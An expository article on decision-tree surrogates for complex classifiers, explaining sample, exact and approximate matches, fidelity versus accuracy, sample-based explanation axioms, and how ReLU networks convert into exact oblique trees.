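# Decision-Tree Surrogates: When a Tree Can Match a Classifier Exactly, and What an Approximate Match Costs

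## Decision trees, surrogates and three meanings of a match

A decision-tree surrogate is a decision tree that imitates another classifier, usually one too complicated for people to follow, so that they can read the tree instead. The other classifier might be a neural network that screens loan applications, or several hundred trees that vote on a diagnosis. In the usual arrangement, described in *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019), the complicated classifier still makes the predictions, and people use the tree to explain them.

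That only makes sense if the tree matches the classifier, and a match can mean three things. The two might agree on every input in some finite sample, on every possible input, or on nearly all inputs, weighted by how often each one turns up. A theorem often cited in favour of tree surrogates proves only the first kind, that for any classifier and any finite sample, some tree agrees with the classifier on that sample. So for each kind of match we should ask whether a matching tree always exists, how big it is, how long it takes to find, and what somebody reading the tree can justifiably believe about the classifier.

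### A loan classifier with three features

Suppose a bank records three yes/no features of each loan applicant: whether their income is above 30,000, whether they are free of other debts, and whether they have a guarantor. The feature space is the set of all possible inputs, here the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of answers. A classifier is a function that gives every input exactly one class. The bank's classifier gives "approve" to anyone with at least two yeses and "refuse" to everyone else. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, also define a classifier as a mapping from the feature space to a set of classes. The definition applies however the function was produced and however good its answers are.

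A decision tree is a tree of yes/no tests on the input, with a class label at each leaf. To classify an input, we start at the top test and follow the branch for each answer until we reach a leaf, whose label is the tree's prediction. The answers along that path, joined by "and", form a rule, and *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses that rule as the explanation of the prediction. A tree's size is its number of leaves, though some authors count tests instead, which gives one fewer when the tests are yes/no. Its depth is the number of tests on its longest path.

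A decision tree for the bank can first test whether income is above 30,000. If it is, the tree approves a debt-free applicant, and approves an indebted one only if they have a guarantor. If income is 30,000 or less, the tree refuses an indebted applicant, and approves a debt-free one only if they have a guarantor. This tree has six leaves and depth three, and it gives the classifier's answer on all eight inputs. No smaller tree can do this if each test uses a single feature. Whichever feature is tested first, the tree must then check whether at least one of the other two is a yes (if the first was a yes) or whether both are (if it was a no), and each of those checks takes three leaves.

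An axis-aligned split tests one feature, while an oblique split tests a weighted sum of several. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the single oblique split "income + debt-free + guarantor is at least 2" reproduces the bank's classifier with two leaves. The names come from how the tests divide a space of numerical features. As Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg explain in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, axis-aligned tests cut the space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, while oblique tests cut it into polyhedra. Because the same classifier can need six leaves with axis-aligned splits but only two with an oblique split, a claim about tree size means little unless it specifies which tests the tree may use. The smaller tree is not obviously easier to read, since the reader has to do the sum.

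People usually want a reason for one particular decision. A strict version of this is a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class whatever the other features are. For an applicant with a high income, no debts and no guarantor, the income and the absence of debts are together a sufficient reason for approval, because having a guarantor would not change the outcome. The income alone is not sufficient. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, also require that no smaller part of the set be sufficient. Amgoud and colleagues drop that condition, so they also count all three answers together, though this gives the applicant very little information. A decision can have several sufficient reasons. For example, an applicant with a high income, no debts and a guarantor has three minimal ones, one for each pair of these features.

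To query a classifier is to obtain its label for an input of one's choice, which requires no view of its inner workings. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the size of its input, so each such claim must specify what "size" means. Amgoud and colleagues report that standard methods take on the order of n²m steps to grow a tree on a sample of m inputs, each with n yes/no features, which is polynomial in both n and m. Querying the classifier on every possible input takes 2ⁿ queries, which is eight for the bank and more than a billion for a lender with 30 features. That number is polynomial in the number of possible inputs but exponential in the number of features.

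### Sample match, exact match, approximate match

Now suppose the bank's analysts do not know the rule. They have a file of six past applicants and the classifier's label for each, and they find that a tree with one test, "income above 30,000?", reproduces all six labels.

| Income above 30,000 | Debt-free | Guarantor | Classifier | One-test tree | In the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | yes |
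| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | yes |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | yes |
| yes | no | no | refuse | approve | no |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse | no |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | yes |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | yes |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | yes |

The one-test tree is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate and explain a given classifier. It is also a sample match, because it agrees with the classifier on every input in a given finite sample. It is not an exact match, which would require agreement on every input in the feature space. An indebted high earner without a guarantor gets "approve" from the tree and "refuse" from the classifier, and a debt-free low earner with a guarantor gets the reverse. The file covers three quarters of the feature space but contains neither of these inputs.

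An approximate match allows some disagreement and puts a number on it. The surrogate T is an approximate match for the classifier f if the two disagree with probability at most ε when inputs come from a stated distribution:

Pr[T(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the one-test tree disagrees with the classifier a quarter of the time, so it is an approximate match for ε = 0.25 and for nothing smaller. If the two kinds on which they disagree make up only 4% of the people who actually apply, the same tree is an approximate match for ε = 0.04. A value of ε therefore means little unless the distribution is also given. The same is true of fidelity, the share of inputs, in a set or under a distribution, on which the surrogate and classifier agree. The one-test tree has a fidelity of 100% on the file, 75% over the feature space and 96% among the bank's applicants.

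An exact match is also a match on every sample and under every distribution, but a match on one sample or under one distribution does not imply an exact match. The sample match is the weakest of the three. It is equivalent to zero error under a distribution that puts all its weight on the sample, so by itself it implies nothing about inputs outside the sample. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish "empirical surrogates", which need to agree with the original only on a finite set of inputs, from "faithful surrogates", which reproduce it exactly over the feature space or a stated part of it. They count most surrogates in use as empirical.

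The difference matters to anyone who takes reasons from the tree. For the one-test tree, an income above 30,000 is a sufficient reason for approval. That rule is true for everyone in the file but false for the bank's classifier. This can happen with only two features. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, the class is 1 when two yes/no features differ and 0 when they are equal, and the sample contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). In that sample, a 0 in the second place guarantees class 0, but the input (1, 0), which is not in the sample, belongs to class 1.

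### Trepan and the reasons for building surrogates

The historical starting point for tree surrogates is Trepan, a mid-1990s algorithm that was the main contribution of Craven's doctoral thesis (Craven, 1996). In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik set the task of producing, from a trained neural network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs as the network does. On many problems, neural networks predicted better than the tree-learning programs of the day, but nobody could see how. Craven and Shavlik argued that designers and users need to know how a system reaches its outputs if they are to trust it, and that a network might also have learned some regularity in the data that would interest scientists.

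An ordinary tree-learning program works from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each test divides the set, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are based on very few examples. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs at each node that satisfy all the tests leading there, then querying the network for their labels. It draws the value of each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated combined, for each split. One of the data sets, on heart disease, had only 303 patients, so most of the examples used for each of its splits were generated.

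The algorithm always expands the leaf with the highest score, which is the estimated share of inputs that reach the leaf multiplied by the estimated share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. It stops growing a branch once it is confident that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same label, and it stops growing the whole tree at a preset limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments. A test may be "m-of-n", meaning that it holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. The bank's classifier is a 2-of-3 test, so a single Trepan node could contain all of it. Such tests keep trees small. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, the Trepan trees averaged 10 tests, against 155 for C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. But some of the complexity has only moved inside the tests, and Renard and colleagues warn that practitioners may find m-of-n tests hard to understand.

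People now build surrogates partly for legal reasons. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, cites the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and argues that sparse trees and rule lists can give this information to people with no technical training. The trees have to be small for this to work. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, would call only very short trees entirely interpretable, if any. Vidal and Ferry report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to the whole practice because an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. She argues that an interpretable model should be used directly wherever it performs well enough.

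The practice has continued regardless. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) describes decision trees as widely used surrogates for whole models. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models fine-tuned as classifiers, extracting rules rather than trees. On average across six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions, and a rule with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%.

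### Agreement with the classifier and accuracy about the world

Those percentages measure fidelity, which is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model gives the true class. For the bank, the true class might be whether an applicant would repay the loan. The six-leaf tree has perfect fidelity, so if the classifier turns away people who would have repaid, the tree turns away the same people. If repayment depended on income alone, the one-test tree would be right about everybody but would still describe the classifier poorly. Páez makes the general point that a scientific model is about some phenomenon, whereas a surrogate is about another model.

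Craven and Shavlik measured both quantities on examples that they had kept out of training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

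In all four tasks the tree grown from the network's answers was more accurate than the one C4.5 grew from the data alone, which is a good argument for Trepan as a way of learning trees. But only the last column, the tree's agreement with the network, shows how well the tree describes the network. In the promoter task, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Each input there either is a promoter or is not, so we can work out that the tree and network disagreed on about 14% of the test cases, and that the tree was right in roughly two fifths of those. These corrections are useful to someone who wants to recognise promoters, but they are errors if the tree is meant to explain how the network works.

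When State and colleagues use a tree as a surrogate, they say that they have to assume high fidelity, which surrogates do not always have. Renard and colleagues trained a forest of 200 trees on 134 monthly economic indicators to predict whether US unemployment would fall, then built surrogates of at most ten nodes with Trepan and their own variants of it. The forest was 82% accurate. The surrogates were between 63% and 75% accurate, with fidelities between 65% and 76%. Even the most faithful surrogate gave the opposite forecast from the forest in about one month out of four, and for those months the path through the tree explains a forecast that the forest did not make.

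## Matching any classifier on a finite sample

For any classifier f and any sample of m distinct inputs, there is a decision tree T with at most m − 1 tests such that T(x) = f(x) for every x in the sample (Amgoud and colleagues, Proposition 4). The classifier could be a neural network or even a table of random labels.

### The proof

We build the tree by splitting the sample until every input is alone. A sample of one input needs a single leaf and no tests. In a larger sample, pick any two inputs. They are distinct, so they differ on some feature, and a test on that feature sends them down different branches. The test divides the sample into groups of a and b inputs, where a + b = m and neither group is empty. Then split each group in the same way. If the trees for the two groups have at most a − 1 and b − 1 tests, the whole tree has at most

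1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1) = m − 1

tests. Each sampled input ends up at its own leaf, and we label that leaf with the class that f gives the input.

Only this last step uses the classifier. The tests depend on the inputs alone, and the leaves can carry any labels, so the theorem holds for every classifier and, for the same reason, shows little about any particular one. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the match may come "by over-fitting, if necessary", which means fitting the tree to accidents of the sample.

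They assume finitely many features with finitely many values each, but the proof only requires the sample to be finite. If two applicants have different incomes, a threshold between them separates the applicants, however many other incomes are possible.

In general we cannot do better than m − 1 yes/no tests, because the classifier may give the m inputs m different classes, and the tree then needs m leaves. Usually far fewer tests are enough, because we can stop splitting a group once all its members have the same label. For the bank's file of six applicants, the upper limit is five tests, but one is enough. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, proved an earlier version of the theorem, for labelled examples rather than for a classifier's answers. He used 14 Saturday mornings, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and labelled as suitable or unsuitable for some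 activity. The theorem's upper limit for this example is 13 tests, and his tree gets all 14 mornings right with three.

### Growing the tree in polynomial time

Quinlan's program, ID3, grows a tree greedily, choosing the test that looks best at each node without planning ahead. For a group with p inputs in one class and q in the other, it measures the uncertainty about the class as

I(p, q) = −(p/(p+q)) log₂(p/(p+q)) − (q/(p+q)) log₂(q/(p+q)),

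which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when all the inputs share a class. The gain from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty of the groups after it, weighted by their sizes. The 14 mornings start at 0.940 bits. Testing the outlook gains 0.246 bits, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 tests the outlook first and then repeats the calculation in each group.

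Utgoff (1989), in *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees*, worked out the cost level by level. With n features and m inputs, choosing the top test means looking up n values for each of m inputs, or nm steps. One level down, several nodes share the inputs, but there are still only m inputs in total, and n − 1 features remain to consider. No path needs to test the same yes/no feature twice, so the tree has at most n levels of tests and the total is

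m(n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = m · n(n + 1)/2,

which is on the order of n²m. For a lender with 30 features and 10,000 past applicants, that comes to 4.65 million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The greedy method finds a matching tree, but not necessarily the smallest one. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* notes that constructing optimal trees is NP-complete, so practical methods rely on rules of thumb like information gain. To match the sample, the program must also keep splitting until every group has a single label. Quinlan later added a statistical check to keep trees from fitting errors in the data. It rejects a test unless there is very strong evidence that the feature is relevant. A tree grown with that check, or a Trepan tree that stops at 15 tests, may not match its sample.

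Theorem 18 of Amgoud and colleagues builds on this to show that an explainer based on a decision tree can be found in polynomial time. An explainer here is a function that takes a classifier, a sample and one input from the sample, and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of feature values. The theorem holds because standard algorithms such as ID3 run in time polynomial in m and the size of the resulting tree, and by Proposition 4, that tree has fewer than m tests.

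Finding a concise reason for the finished tree's answer takes slightly more work than reading a path, because the path can include unnecessary feature values. In the bank's six-leaf tree, an indebted applicant with a high income and a guarantor passes through three tests, but the income and the guarantor are a sufficient reason for approval without the debts. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) reports that earlier work proved that explanations read off paths can be arbitrarily redundant. A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for the tree's answer if it contradicts at least one test result on the path to every leaf of another class, since no input with those values can then reach such a leaf. To shorten an explanation, we can start with all the values on the path, try dropping each in turn, and leave it out if the remaining set is still a sufficient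 reason. With at most m leaves and n features, this also takes time polynomial in n and m.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of features and the size of the sample, not in the 2ⁿ inputs in the feature space. The difference is large even for checking one proposed reason. Amgoud and colleagues report that checking it against the sample takes on the order of mn steps. Checking it against the whole feature space is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. If the classifier is a black box that we can only query, the check takes exponential time.

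These results apply to a finite sample, a limit that is easy to omit when repeating them. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, claims that any classifier has a decision-tree surrogate that "exactly matches its decision boundary", and that approximate surrogates are computable in polynomial time. A decision boundary is the border between classes across the whole feature space, and Proposition 4 guarantees an exact match there only when the sample contains every possible input. In that case, m is the size of the feature space, so a running time polynomial in m may be too long to be practical.

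### Why reasons taken from a sample can contradict each other

Amgoud and colleagues wanted a matching tree to solve a problem with explanations. If we cannot search the whole feature space for sufficient reasons, we might accept reasons that hold on a sample. They drew up ten axioms, or desirable properties, for explainers that rely on a sample, and five of them matter here.

| Axiom | What it requires |
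|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every explanation of an input consists of feature values that the input has |
| Validity | No sampled input of another class has all the values in the explanation |
| Success | Every sampled input gets at least one explanation |
| Coherence | Explanations for inputs of different classes can never both apply to one possible input |
| Irreducibility | Dropping any value from an explanation would let in a sampled input of another class |

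No explainer can satisfy Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together, though each sounds reasonable. The proof needs only three inputs with two yes/no features, written as pairs of digits. Suppose the sample contains 01 in class A, 10 in class B and 00 in class C.

We first need Validity, which says that an explanation for one class applies to no sampled input of another class. It follows from the other axioms. If an explanation did apply to a sampled input of another class, that input would also have its own explanation by Success, which would apply to it by Feasibility. Coherence forbids explanations for different classes from applying to the same input.

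For the input 01, the value "second = 1" is enough for class A on this sample, because no other sampled input has it. The value "first = 0" is not enough, because 00 has it too. Using both values would be valid, but Irreducibility rules it out because "first = 0" is redundant. Success requires some explanation, so it must be "second = 1". By the same argument, the explanation for 10 must be "first = 1". But the input 11, which is not in the sample, has both values, so one explanation puts it in class A and the other in class B, which violates Coherence.

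This requires the input 00. Without it, an explainer could use "second = 1" for 01 and "second = 0" for 10, and no input could satisfy both conditions. With 00 in the sample, "second = 0" no longer distinguishes class B from class C.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier had met this conflict a year earlier in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), which offered explanation functions that satisfy either Success or Coherence, but not both. The 2024 paper instead gives up Irreducibility, since a few unnecessary details seem less serious than a missing or erroneous explanation. It argues that the law increasingly entitles people to an explanation, which favours Success, and that explanations should not be erroneous, which favours Coherence.

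### One surrogate for all the explanations

The surrogate explainer finds a tree T that agrees with f on the sample, then explains each sampled input by giving T's sufficient reasons over the whole feature space. The explanations are coherent because they all come from a single function. If a reason for class A and a reason for class B both applied to some input z, T would have to give z both classes, but T gives every input exactly one.

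The other axioms are easy to check. Success holds because the full set of an input's feature values is always a sufficient reason. Feasibility holds by construction. Validity holds because T agrees with f on the sample.

In the three-input example, one matching tree tests the first feature and gives class B if it is 1. Otherwise it tests the second feature, and gives class A for a 1 and class C for a 0. The reason for 10 is "first = 1", and the shortest reason for 01 is now "first = 0 and second = 1", so they cannot both apply to 11. However, "first = 0" is unnecessary on the sample. The tree also puts 11 in class B, although the sample contains no evidence about 11. A tree that tested the second feature first would put it in class A.

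Other explainers can satisfy the same axioms. The simplest explains each input by listing all its feature values, which is always coherent but not useful. But Amgoud and colleagues prove that for any coherent set of valid explanations covering the whole sample, there is a surrogate that agrees with f on the sample and has all of those explanations as sufficient reasons. So the surrogate approach can reproduce any such set if we choose the right surrogate, but we can't tell from the sample which one that is.

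### The antelope and the crow

The paper's worked example uses a standard data set of 101 zoo animals, with 16 features and seven classes, including mammals, birds and fish. Amgoud and colleagues assumed a classifier that labels every animal correctly, rather than training one.

On this sample, a shortest reason for calling the antelope a mammal is that it gives milk, and a shortest reason for calling the crow a bird is that it has feathers. No animal in the data has both features, but the feature space includes animals that do, and each of them would be both a mammal and a bird according to these two reasons.

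The rival method, the "irrefutable explainer", avoids such contradictions by keeping a reason only if no possible animal could satisfy both that reason and any sample-based reason for another class. For the antelope, this produced a reason with 14 features: it has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs, gives milk, breathes, is at least as big as a cat, has no feathers, lays no eggs, and is not airborne, aquatic, predatory or venomous. Dropping any one of these features would make the explanation refutable.

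The surrogate method ran ID3 until the tree classified all 101 animals correctly. The tree first tests whether the animal gives milk, because that separates the mammals in the data from everything else. The reason for the antelope's classification is that it gives milk, and the reason for the crow's is that it gives no milk and has feathers, so the two reasons no longer conflict.

A reason with one feature is much easier to take in than one with 14, but it is also a much broader claim. The 14-feature reason leaves open only whether the animal has fins and whether it is domesticated, so it covers four possible animals. "Gives milk" covers half of the feature space, which is at least 32,768 possible animals. Both methods used the same 101 animals. The surrogate's reason is short because the tree classifies every milk-giving animal as a mammal, including feathered ones, which nobody queried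 the classifier about. Because the classifier was hypothetical, the example is good evidence about the length of explanations but not about whether they are true.

### A tree that is wrong everywhere outside its sample

A match on a sample can fail badly elsewhere, as in the earlier exclusive-or example, where the class is 1 when two yes/no features differ. The sample is again 00 and 01.

| Input | In the sample | Classifier | Tree testing the second feature |
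|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | no | 0 | 1 |

ID3 would grow this tree because the first feature is 0 throughout the sample, so testing it gains no information, while testing the second gains one bit. The tree uses one test, as the theorem allows for m = 2. It matches the classifier on both sampled inputs and on neither of the other two, so its fidelity is 100% on the sample, 0% outside it and 50% over the whole feature space.

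The tree's reason for 00 is "second = 0", whereas the classifier's only sufficient reason is both values together. Yet the tree's explanations satisfy Coherence, since "second = 0" and "second = 1" can never both apply. Coherence only compares explanations with each other, so a set of explanations can satisfy it while misdescribing the classifier. This weakens the argument that we should keep Coherence to avoid erroneous explanations, although Coherence does rule out contradictory reasons, which cannot both be true of the classifier.

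Adding the input 10 to the sample does not make the tree match the classifier on every input. Two tests are now enough to match all three sampled inputs, but whichever feature is tested first, the resulting tree puts 11 in class 1, while the classifier puts it in class 0.

Four classifiers give 00 class 0 and 01 class 1, as in the original sample, because each of the other two inputs can belong to either class. The procedure returns the same tree for all four, and that tree exactly matches only one of them.

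Amgoud and colleagues describe the choice of surrogate as "essentially an arbitrary choice" and accept that its explanations need not be explanations of the classifier over the feature space. They also report that the surrogate explainer fails a property they call Fidelity, which requires an explainer to return every real sufficient reason of the classifier, whatever else it returns. This property is different from the percentage of agreement defined earlier.

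In an example from their proofs, a surrogate matches the classifier on the sample but misses one of the classifier's sufficient reasons. The classifier outputs the second feature, so "second = 0" is a sufficient reason for its decision on 00. The sample is 00 and 01, and the surrogate gives class 0 to 00 and class 1 to everything else. Because the surrogate puts 10 in class 1, "second = 0" is not a sufficient reason for its decision on 00.

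More data can even remove a correct explanation. In the same example, the first surrogate correctly gives "second = 1" as a reason for 01. After 10 is added to the sample, a surrogate that gives class 1 only to 01 matches the classifier on all three inputs. But this surrogate puts 11 in class 0, so "second = 1" is no longer one of its reasons, even though it is still a correct reason for the classifier.

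These failures don't imply that matching trees usually do badly. One of Quinlan's chess tasks had 715 distinct positions when described by 49 yes/no features. Trees grown from a random 20% of them classified more than 84% of the rest correctly, compared with about 65% for always choosing the more common class. In a simpler task with 1,987 objects, accuracy was 98%. The labels in these tasks were facts about the objects rather than a classifier's answers, but the tree-growing procedure is the same. Quinlan's explanation was that simple trees tend to capture real structure. This gives some reason to expect a small tree that matches a large sample to do well on other inputs, but only if the classifier has such structure, which Proposition 4 does not assume.

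### When the tree uses simpler features than the classifier

The theorem's proof separates any two sampled inputs by a feature on which they differ, so the tree must be able to test such a feature. Amgoud and colleagues' setting meets this condition because the tree and the classifier use the same features. People who build surrogates often simplify the features first to make the tree easier to read, and then the condition can fail.

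Quinlan calls the features inadequate if two examples have identical values for every feature but belong to different classes, in which case no tree can classify both correctly. So a surrogate tree built on simplified descriptions can match the classifier on a sample if and only if the classifier assigns the same class to any two sampled inputs with the same description. The condition is necessary because a tree must give identical descriptions the same class, and sufficient because the original proof then applies to the distinct descriptions.

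A tree may be unable to match a classifier exactly if it leaves out a feature the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier uses all four features in Quinlan's table of Saturday mornings and produces its 14 labels, but we leave out wind to make the surrogate simpler. Two of the mornings are rainy, mild and humid, but the classifier labels the calm one suitable and the windy one unsuitable. Two others are rainy and cool with normal humidity, and their labels also differ. Any tree that doesn't use wind must get at least one morning in each pair wrong, so it can match at most 12 of the 14 labels, however many tests it has.

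The same thing could happen at the bank. If the real classifier used exact incomes with a cutoff of 35,000, and the surrogate could only test "income above 30,000", the surrogate would give the same answer for two applicants who earned 32,000 and 40,000 and had the same debts and guarantors. If the classifier refused one and approved the other, the surrogate would be wrong about one of them.

*LIMEtree* (2020) includes a fidelity guarantee for surrogate trees built on k yes/no features, such as whether a given part of an image is visible or blanked out. A tree allowed 2ᵏ leaves, one for each combination of feature values, is certain to match the classifier exactly. The guarantee holds when each combination stands for one particular altered image, because the classifier then gives that combination a single class. If a combination covers many different images, the classifier may put them in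 different classes, and extra leaves cannot separate them.

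## Matching a classifier on every input

When the feature space is finite, every classifier has a tree that matches it exactly. With n yes/no features, we can test all n on every path. This complete tree has 2ⁿ leaves, one for each possible input, and we label each leaf with the class that the classifier gives that input. The same method works for features with more than two values, and only the number of leaves changes. For example, three features with 4, 5 and 10 possible values allow 200 inputs, so 200 leaves are enough.

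A complete tree is a lookup table, with eight leaves for the bank and more than a billion for the lender with 30 features. Each path lists the value of every feature, so each rule covers a single input and doesn't show how the classifier labels any other.

The fidelity guarantee in *LIMEtree* relies on complete trees. Its main example is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments that can each be blacked out, so the complete tree has 256 leaves, one for each possible image. The paper compares this to "extreme overfitting". *LIMEtree* also gives a weaker guarantee for smaller trees. Of the images that reach each leaf, the method takes the one with the fewest blacked-out segments, queries the classifier on it and copies the answer into the leaf. A tree with four leaves is then certain to match the classifier on four of the 256 images. For "what if" questions about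 the others, the paper suggests querying the classifier directly.

It is hard to guarantee that a tree matches a classifier on every input when the features are numerical, because people usually sort the values into bins, which loses distinctions the classifier may use.

### Boxes and diagonals

When the features can take any real value, the inputs that reach a given leaf of an axis-aligned tree form a box, with one interval of allowed values, possibly unbounded, for each feature. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, therefore describes the region a tree assigns to a class as a finite union of boxes.

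The converse also holds. If each class occupies a finite union of boxes, we can build a tree that tests every threshold where a box begins or ends, and each of its leaves then lies entirely within one class. So a finite axis-aligned tree can match a classifier exactly if and only if each class occupies a finite union of boxes. A forest of axis-aligned trees meets this condition because its trees use finitely many thresholds in total, but the single tree that replaces it may be enormous.

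A tree with finitely many leaves cannot match the rule "x₁ is at least x₂" on every input. A bank would be using this rule if it approved a loan exactly when the applicant's savings were at least as large as the loan. Infinitely many inputs have x₁ = x₂, so two of them, (s, s) and (t, t) with s < t, must reach the same leaf. That leaf is a box, so it also contains (s, t). The rule gives "yes" for (s, s) and "no" for (s, t), but the leaf has only one label, so the tree gets one of them wrong.

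The argument holds for any square that the diagonal crosses, however small, and for any method of finding the tree. A staircase of boxes can follow the diagonal closely but never exactly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the feature space is finite and an exact tree is possible in principle, but this helps little in practice. If savings and loan are 32-bit whole numbers, each of the 4.3 billion inputs on the diagonal needs its own leaf.

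An oblique tree needs only one test, "x₁ − x₂ is at least 0". A tree of depth k with such tests has at most 2ᵏ leaves. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) explains that each leaf's region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for every test on its path. These regions have flat sides and are convex, so a region that contains two points also contains the straight line between them.

Oblique trees cannot exactly match curved borders, for nearly the same reason that axis-aligned trees cannot exactly match diagonal ones. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, trained networks on a problem where the class is 1 if x₁² + x₂² ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many inputs lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 5, all in class 1. Any finite oblique tree puts at least two of these inputs in the same leaf. That leaf also contains their midpoint, which lies inside the circle and belongs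 to class 0.

### From a ReLU network to an oblique tree

The circle has no exact oblique tree, but the networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained on this problem do, because the borders between their classes have only straight sides. A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. We call the unit active when the result is positive.

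Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, converts a network into a tree one unit at a time:

1. For each unit in the first layer, test whether its weighted sum is positive. The sum is over the input features, so this is an oblique split.
2. On any given path, we now know which first-layer units are active. Each outputs either its weighted sum or 0, so the sum computed by a second-layer unit is itself a weighted sum of the original features. Test whether it is positive.
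3. Continue through the remaining layers. At the end of each path, every output of the network is a fixed linear formula in the features.
4. To get a class, compare the formulas for the class scores. The difference between two linear formulas is linear, so these comparisons are oblique splits too.

In matrix form, a network with two hidden layers computes

W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀x,

where x is the input with an extra 1 attached to carry the constants, the W's are the network's weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The weights never change. The path fixes the D's, and then the whole product is a single matrix.

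For example, suppose a network compares two thermometers with readings a and b. In the first layer, unit 1 computes a − b and unit 2 computes b − a. In the second layer, unit 3 adds their outputs and subtracts 2. The "alarm" score is unit 3's output, and the "no alarm" score is always 1.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Test for unit 3 | Alarm score if unit 3 is active | Final test for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
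| active | inactive | a − b − 2 > 0 | a − b − 2 | a − b > 3 |
| inactive | active | b − a − 2 > 0 | b − a − 2 | b − a > 3 |
| inactive | inactive | −2 > 0, never true | – | – |
| active | active | impossible | – | – |

The test for unit 3 depends on the path. Each path in the full tree has three tests for the units and one for the scores, so the tree has 16 leaves. Many of these are unreachable, since a cannot be both above and below b. When both first-layer units are inactive, a equals b and unit 3 is always inactive. Without the unreachable leaves and unnecessary score comparisons, seven leaves remain.

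Even seven is more than we need. The network raises the alarm when the readings differ by more than 3 degrees, and a tree with two tests and three leaves can express this by checking whether a − b > 3 and then whether b − a > 3. The conversion produces an exact tree, but not necessarily the smallest one.

Nguyen and colleagues had already published a similar conversion for ReLU classifiers. Their example is a small exclusive-or network that produces four cases, one of them impossible. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) also gives a conversion algorithm, for single-output networks that either classify inputs or predict numbers.

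### Counting the paths

An activation pattern records which units are active for a given input. A network with h ReLU units has up to 2ʰ patterns, or 1,048,576 for 20 units. Comparing two class scores at the end can double the number of leaves. Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 units would already produce 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion, and calls such a tree intractable.

These are upper limits, and how close a network comes to them depends partly on the number of features. With two features and one layer of 20 units, each unit divides the plane along a line. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most k regions, which gives a total of at most

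1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211.

But if there are 20 features and each unit responds to a different one, all 1,048,576 patterns can occur.

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, treat this growth as an advantage. They show that M units can implicitly represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves because its branches share weights. Writing the tree out in full removes this sharing, so each branch needs its own copy of the combined weights.

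The conversion also works for other activation functions made of straight pieces. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give a formula in which a function with r pieces splits each node r ways, so h units produce up to rʰ patterns. With three pieces instead of two, the maximum number of patterns for 20 units rises from about a million to about 3.5 billion.

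### Smooth activation functions

Aytekin claims in the abstract that any network with any activation function has an exactly equivalent decision tree. For smooth activation functions, Aytekin treats the curve as having infinitely many straight pieces, so even one unit requires a node with infinitely many branches. Aytekin acknowledges that this "might not be a useful result" and suggests keeping the tree finite by replacing the curve with a few straight pieces. The resulting tree matches the modified network exactly but only approximates the original.

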